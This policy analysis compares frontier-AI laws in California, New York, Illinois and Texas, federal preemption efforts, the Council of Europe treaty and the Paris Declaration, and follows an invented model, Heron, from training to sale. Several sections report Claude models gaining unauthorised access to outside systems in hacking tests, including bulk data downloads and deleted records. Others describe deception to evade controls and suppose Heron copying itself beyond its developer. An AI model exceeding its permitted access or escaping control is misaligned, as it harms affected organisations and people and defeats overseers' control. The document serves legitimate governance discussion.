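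Only the attorney general can sue to enforce HB 149's bans on private companies, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. After a complaint, the attorney general can ask a developer what type of data it used to train a system. This is one of the few parts of the act that could give officials information about a frontier model.

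### Three laws for frontier developers

California passed the first of the laws aimed at frontier developers, and New York later rewrote its own law to match it more closely. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliated companies, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

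Illinois modelled its act on the other two. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the act's reporting deadlines, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
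| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
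| Main addition | Protection for whistleblowers | Registration with a new state office | Annual independent audit |

The California, New York and Illinois laws are all about catastrophic risk. California and New York define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An earlier draft of the Illinois law, *SB0315*, set the same thresholds for harm.

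Under the California and New York laws, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic information, such as a model's intended uses, but they too must report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

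Both laws also cover models that a company uses internally. The company's framework must address the risk that such a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it arranges another schedule. The public cannot see these summaries.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as an unauthorised access incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a state office might not hear about a theft until the thieves had used the model to hurt someone. A loss of control is also reportable only if it causes death or injury. The main exception, which developers must report even if no one is hurt, is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a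 way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act is almost the reverse of a rule that binds only the public sector. Only a "person" can be a frontier developer under the act, which defines the term as an individual, company or other non-governmental body. The act also exempts a public computing consortium and academic research at universities in the state. It would not apply to a New York state agency that trained a frontier model. Hardly any public bodies train such models, so leaving them out matters much less than leaving out companies would.

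Illinois will go further than the others from 1 January 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Their framework duties start on the same date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company has kept to its own published standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass, as with the audits in the White House Accord, but a company that skips the audit in Illinois will break the law.

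### Whether a state can stop a training run

None of the three frontier laws lets officials refuse permission for a training run or order a developer to stop one. New York comes closest to requiring a licence, since a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs.

The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not have to describe the model or its risks, and the act does not provide for the office to reject it on safety grounds. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would come to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

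The original version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing, but not from training, a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill placed broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 2026 amendment replaced the bill's contents with duties much closer to California's.

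The laws could delay training indirectly by giving some legal force to commitments that used to be voluntary. For example, a company's framework might promise to pause training when a model becomes able to help with biological weapons, until better security is in place. If the company kept training anyway, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can also remove the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine may also cost less than a delay.

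The Texas attorney general could in principle act against an AI system before its release. HB 149 bans developing a system for certain purposes and lets the attorney general ask a court for an order against further violations. It rules out civil penalties for a system that has not been deployed, but does not expressly rule out such an order. However, the attorney general would have to prove a prohibited intent, which a company training a general-purpose model will rarely have.

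The frontier laws are more useful as a source of information. Officials will learn about risks from internal use that companies could otherwise keep to themselves. California protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's office can make further rules on reporting and publication. But if officials discover a dangerous training run this way, the state will need another law or the developer's cooperation to stop it. The EU can at least restrict the sale of a model that has already been trained.

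### The federal plan to displace state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. States can similarly override local rules, as HB 149 and SB 53 both do for certain rules on AI.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national AI standard and told the Department of Justice to challenge inconsistent state laws, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. It instructed White House advisers to propose a federal statute that would preempt state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

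The proposed statute was to exempt otherwise lawful state rules in a few areas, including child safety, most rules on data centres, and state governments' own procurement and use of AI. The exceptions did not limit the lawsuits or the threat to funding, which the administration could pursue without waiting for Congress.

If Congress passed a broad preemption law with these exceptions, Texas would keep SB 1964 and the parts of HB 149 that govern public agencies. HB 149's ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material would probably also survive, but its other bans on private companies would be at risk. California, New York and Illinois could lose their frontier laws, since those laws regulate how private companies develop and manage models. A state could then require an official to test a chatbot before using it but could not require the developer to report that the underlying model had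 escaped control.

States might use the exception for procurement to get some of this back. California could, for example, refuse to buy from any developer that did not publish a safety framework. As with federal purchases, conditions on the product itself would be easier to defend in court than conditions on the rest of the company's work. In 1986, in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould*, the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchasing power to regulate those companies.

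### Congress and the courts

Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed that December. The White House tried again in 2026 with a national policy framework that would preempt state laws regulating "AI development", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law. By then California's act had been in force for eleven months, and New York had opened registration for large developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

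An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so unless Congress acts, the administration has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A conflict with federal law is hard to show because Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI.

The administration could also argue that a state may not regulate business nationwide. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms are in other states. Like that law, the frontier laws apply the same rules to in-state and out-of-state companies.

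Free speech may be a better argument against SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define contested categories such as hate speech. A developer could object that having to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk also forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. The argument would be weaker against a requirement to report confidentially that an incident has occurred. If a court struck down part of SB 53 on these grounds, the rest of the act could remain in force.

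California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Under the contract exception, a federal agency might be able to relieve a developer of a particular state duty through the terms of a purchase, without a vote in Congress.

A state that depends on federal money may stop enforcing a law that is still valid, before any court has ruled. While Congress was considering the moratorium, Abbott wrote in the signing statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) that state agencies would be told to protect their federal funding if federal law did prohibit states from enforcing AI rules.

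### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot build a different model for each state. A developer might have to follow whichever state has the strictest rules, so voters in California would in effect decide what people in Ohio can use. Many also fear that conflicting rules will slow American companies in competing with China, and that lawyers' fees will hurt small firms most.

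*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could afford to avoid them.

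The patchwork argument is fairly weak for these three laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, and the heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument is stronger for laws on discrimination and automated decisions, where states have chosen different definitions and the rules can affect thousands of ordinary businesses. Congress could address those laws without changing the frontier laws.

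Opponents of preemption object mainly to removing state rules before a federal replacement exists. If Congress had displaced the three laws in 2026, developers' main federal safety commitments would have been the voluntary ones in the White House Accord. States can also try different approaches, and the Illinois audits may show whether outside checks work before the whole country adopts them. But a state office may have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models, and it has no access to classified information about threats such as biological weapons. These are good reasons for Congress to pass a strong national law.

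A federal law could initially leave the state laws in place. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of their own if it is at least about as strict. A developer could then follow the federal reporting rules in both states, but would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

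## What each set of rules covers as a frontier model is built, tested and sold

Rules for the public sector and rules for developers start to apply at different points in a model's life. The differences are easiest to see by following one example. Heron is an invented model, and its developer is an invented company in California. The company trains Heron with more than 10^26 operations and earns more than $500 million a year. It is therefore a large frontier developer under American state law, and EU regulators would presume that Heron poses systemic risk. Heron goes through six stages:

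1. The company trains the model for four months.
2. It tests Heron for dangerous abilities, including hacking.
3. For half a year, 3,000 employees use Heron to write software and help build its successor. Nobody outside the company has access.
4. The company releases Heron to the public in North America and Europe.
5. A welfare agency buys a version that scores benefit claims for likely fraud.
6. A defence ministry buys a version that suggests military targets.

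The table shows who has duties at each stage, assuming that all the rules are in force and that each buyer is in a place where they apply.

| Rules | Training | Testing | Internal deployment | Public release | Sale to a welfare agency | Sale to a defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Nobody | The state, if the tests could interfere with rights | Disputed | The state | The state | Nobody |
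| Canadian and British rules for departments | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The agency | The ministry, with wide exceptions |
| US federal memoranda | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The agency, and the company by contract | The department, except for national security systems |
| EU AI Act | The company, if it plans an EU release | The company, if it plans an EU release | Disputed | The company | The company and the agency | Nobody, if the system is only for military use |
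| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company, as before | The company, as before |

The Framework Convention was still not in force in autumn 2026, and the Council of Europe's AI news up to 24 November listed no ratification after the EU's. The table leaves out Switzerland because it has not published its draft law, and Texas because most of its bans on private companies require an intent that Heron's developer does not have.

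The Canadian, British and US federal rules have no effect in the first four stages because they apply only once a public body buys or uses a system. The treaty could apply earlier because it covers an AI system's whole life, but the research exemption excludes most of the training stage.

The treaty's exemption does not cover "testing or similar activities" that could interfere with human rights. If the company trained Heron on private messages it had collected without permission, a critic could argue that the treaty applies because this was a similar activity that threatened people's privacy. But collecting data is not much like running a test, and data protection law deals with the problem more directly.

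If Heron developed a dangerous ability during training, the treaty would still call on governments to exchange information about the risk, as appropriate. But they might not know about it, because the treaty does not require the company to tell them. The AI Act would require the company to notify the European Commission about a training run of this size if it planned to release Heron in the EU.

### A model that only employees use

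Suppose the company decides never to release Heron, but its employees use it every day to write software, draft contracts and design the next model. The research exemption applies only to AI systems "not yet made available for use", and that phrase has two plausible readings.

On the narrow reading, a company makes a system available by supplying it to someone else. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report offers some support for this, since its list of activities puts "supply/making the systems available for use" in one item and deployment in another. The EU's declaration also mentions "making available" and "using" separately, although one party's declaration cannot settle what the treaty means. The narrow reading also fits how companies develop software, since employees who try out a prototype and report its faults are helping to develop it. Heron could then remain a research project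 for as long as the company did not supply it to anyone else, even with 3,000 daily users.

Under the broad reading, a system is available once anyone can use it for real work. Article 3(3) of the Framework Convention does not mention customers, the public or a market. Article 16 also calls for testing systems, where appropriate, "before making them available for first use", presumably to find problems before anyone relies on them. The first person to rely on a system may be an employee.

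The public sector provides a stronger argument for the broad reading. Suppose a tax office builds a program to choose whom to audit and never supplies it to another body. On the narrow reading, the office has not made the program available for use, so it could try to claim the research exemption while auditing real taxpayers, which the negotiators are very unlikely to have wanted.

The exemption covers only "research and development activities", so a defender of the narrow reading could correctly say that it would not cover choosing people to audit. For the same reason, it would not cover the company's use of Heron to draft its contracts or rank its job applicants, whichever reading of "available" is right.

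Using Heron to build its successor is the hardest case. This is research on the successor, which nobody can use yet, but it is also everyday use of Heron. The broad reading is more convincing for a model that thousands of people rely on. Even so, the company would have its best claim to the exemption here, and this is the use that most worries people who fear that AI development could escape human control.

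Even if the broad reading were accepted, the treaty would not put any duty on the company. It would cover Heron's internal deployment only if that deployment could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and most governments would then only have to address the risk. Norway has promised to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, so it would also have to consider requiring tests before employees first used a model like Heron.

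A government could avoid the dispute by defining the phrase in its own statute. The AI Act leaves similar doubt about whether it covers models that a company never releases. California's and New York's laws avoid this problem by expressly covering internal use.

### Tests that reach outside systems

The treaty's exception for testing matters more now that models can act on computer networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target, and its instructions indicated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

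If the same thing happened to Heron before its release, in a country bound by the treaty, that country's government would have to decide whether the test could interfere with human rights. In one of the real incidents, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. If such data concerned identifiable people, the test put their privacy at risk. A company that lost only business records would have a weaker claim, though the European human rights system also protects companies' property.

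The exception covers testing "undertaken in such a way" that it has the potential to interfere with rights. A hacking exercise on a machine with an open internet connection has that potential even if the model never uses the connection. Heron's developer could argue that an accident should not count because it had planned a sealed test, but "potential" refers to what could happen, whatever the tester intended.

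Without a limit, this argument would leave little of the exemption, because any test can go wrong. One reasonable limit would be to keep a test exempt unless ordinary precautions would have revealed the danger. In the real incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner. Under that limit, a mathematics test would remain exempt, but a hacking test in an unchecked environment would not.

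A government that waited for proof of interference could be months late. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. To prevent this kind of harm, a government would have to require precautions before such tests begin.

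It is also unclear how much of the research the exception would bring back under the treaty. The Explanatory Report makes harmless testing one of the conditions for the exemption, so a single dangerous test might bring back all the research on Heron. On a more cautious reading, the treaty would cover only the test.

The American frontier laws might not have helped much here. California and New York mostly require reports of incidents that kill or injure someone, or in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The assessment mentions no deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight. The company published its findings anyway, which another developer might not have done, and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate for an initial eight weeks.

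A public body can run tests like these too. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this test, the model was meant to have internet access. The institute is part of a government department, so if the UK ratified the treaty, it would have to apply the treaty in full to similar tests, unless it treated them as national security work. If Heron's developer ran the same test in London, the UK would only have to address the risks, and the company might face no new duty.

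### The sale to a welfare agency

The public-sector rules are most useful at the fifth stage. Suppose the welfare agency handles 500,000 claims a year and Heron wrongly flags 1% of them as likely fraud. If the agency stopped payment on every flagged claim, 5,000 people would lose money they were entitled to. Those people could struggle to pay rent, and many would not know that software had played a part.

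Under the treaty, the state would have to give these claimants a real chance to contest the decision. Canada's directive could require a human to make the decision, and the American memorandum could require the agency to test Heron first. The British standard would only require the agency to publish a description of the tool, which would not by itself let claimants challenge a decision.

These rules suit the problem because the agency controls how its staff use the score. It can correct a wrong decision, repay the claimant or stop using Heron altogether. The Explanatory Report's first example of a relevant AI use is the distribution of welfare benefits.

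The Council of Europe is also preparing practical procurement guidelines for public buyers. A working group met to discuss them in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET*, a list of meetings of its committee on new technologies. The guidelines will form part of HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November, local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended a HUDERIA course in Paris. Such guidance could help the welfare agency ask Heron's developer better questions before signing a contract, but HUDERIA is not legally binding.

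### The sale to a defence ministry

Most of these protections do not apply when the buyer wants Heron for military operations. The treaty and the Canadian and American rules for agencies largely exclude such uses, and the AI Act exempts AI systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The laws of war still apply to the ministry. For example, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international armed conflicts must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Reviewers could examine whether the targeting version of Heron can tell soldiers from civilians, but they would have little reason to ask whether the developer had trained the underlying model safely.

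The ministry might also use Heron for office work that is harder to classify, such as calculating pensions or ranking applicants for civilian jobs. The Explanatory Report limits the national security exemption to activities that relate to protecting the state's security interests, but it sets no such limit for "matters relating to national defence". A ministry could therefore argue that everything it does relates to defence. The better view is that the treaty covers a pension calculation, because it has so little to do with defending the country. The Canadian and American rules can also cover a defence department's ordinary administrative work.

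Suppose instead that the ministry used Heron to search residents' private messages. If the searches counted as national defence, the treaty would not apply. If they counted as national security, the government could exempt them only on the understanding that they complied with human rights law. In either case, people in Council of Europe member states could bring a human rights complaint about the surveillance, although they might never learn that it had happened.

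The developer would keep its duties for the version of Heron it sells to the public, despite the military sale. The AI Act's military exclusion covers the targeting system, but the developer would still have to assess the systemic risks of the general-purpose model behind it. The state frontier laws would also still apply, except that California's law gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

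If a company trained a model only for a defence ministry, the AI Act would have little or no effect, because the company would not offer the model on the civilian market. If the company was in California, then apart from the contract, the state's frontier law could be the main public source of rules on how it managed catastrophic risk, though a federal contract could weaken that law's effect.

### Loss of control during development

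Public-sector rules work best when an official makes a decision about someone or a public body watches people. The treaty's preamble, for instance, mentions "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". In both situations, a public body can change what it does, and someone usually has a reason to complain.

Rules for welfare offices were not written to address loss of control during development. Suppose that Heron, while helping to build its successor, copies itself to computers outside the company and its developer cannot get it back. No public body has bought the model, and nobody has received a decision they could appeal. The people at risk may not know that Heron exists. To prevent this, the developer would need secure computers, close monitoring and a way to stop the model quickly.

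A government could still use parts of the treaty to deal with the problem. Article 16 calls for measures against risks to human rights, and a model outside its developer's control could threaten people's lives. The Explanatory Report states that the treaty can cover future risks as well as current ones. It also lists the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on the risks of frontier AI, among the documents that inspired the negotiations, so the negotiators knew about these concerns.

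None of the treaty's articles mentions loss of control, and the research exemption covers much of the period in which it could first happen. The preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so the parties could negotiate a separate agreement on frontier models, but they would have to decide again whether to bind companies.

### The Paris Declaration

Some international promises do name developers. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that covers misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. Neither the United States nor China signed.

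| Subject | What the signatories promised | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop a model, "including during training and internal use" | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose a model's abilities, limitations and known risks | No date, and no stated audience |
| Outside evaluation | Developers will support qualified independent evaluators | Only where appropriate and in line with existing practice |
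| Safety standards | Signatories will comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise | No effect where an authority has no standard |
| Incidents | Signatories will share information and develop early warning systems | No list of incidents that a company must report |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Depends on each country's law |
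| Liability | Governments recognise the need for clear responsibility for large-scale damage | No promise to pass a law |

The first promise covers training and employees' use of the model, two stages that the treaty largely leaves out. If Heron's developer signed the declaration and kept its word, it would have a way to stop the model at both stages, but it would not have promised to stop Heron in any particular situation. The promise also would not help with copies that other people were running on their own computers. This matters for companies that publish their models' weights, since anyone can then copy the model and try to remove its safeguards. Developers only "acknowledge" that risk and the importance of addressing it.

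A shutdown mechanism is also useful only if someone notices the danger in time. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the company found out what had happened long after the tests had ended. Developers who signed the declaration recognised the importance of monitoring models' abilities in real time, but that is a weaker commitment than the one on shutdown.

The Paris Declaration is not legally binding. The Dutch government published it as a diplomatic statement, and it contains no deadline, no penalty and no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks a promise.

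National law could make some of the promises enforceable, for instance if a large developer repeated the shutdown promise in the safety framework it publishes in California. But a company that signed the declaration and did nothing might not break any law.

Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had reportedly threatened to stay out of the Framework Convention if it applied to companies, yet in Paris they endorsed a text that addresses developers directly. They may have become more worried about frontier AI in the meantime, but it was also easier to agree on promises that nobody has to turn into law.

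### The Council of Europe's agreement with Microsoft

In October 2026 the Council of Europe also signed an agreement directly with Microsoft in Strasbourg, as Daws (2026) reported in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

An agreement of this kind commits the two sides to work together. It is not a law about how Microsoft trains or tests its models, and the Council of Europe has no power to regulate or fine the company. The agreement also cannot change the treaty's clause on private actors, because only the parties to the treaty can amend it. Other developers, including Heron's, have no duties under the agreement.

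Cooperation could still help the Council of Europe write guidance for public buyers, because Microsoft's engineers know things about AI systems that government officials do not. But Microsoft sells software to governments, so it has a commercial interest in what those buyers are advised to ask of suppliers. Officials would also need to hear from its competitors and from people the software affects.

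The Council of Europe has made similar arrangements before. In November 2017 it exchanged letters with eight technology companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and with six associations. The aim, according to its announcement, was to promote an open and safe internet that respected human rights. In a later description of these partnerships, it still called protecting human rights "primarily the task of states", but argued that states could no longer do it without help from others.
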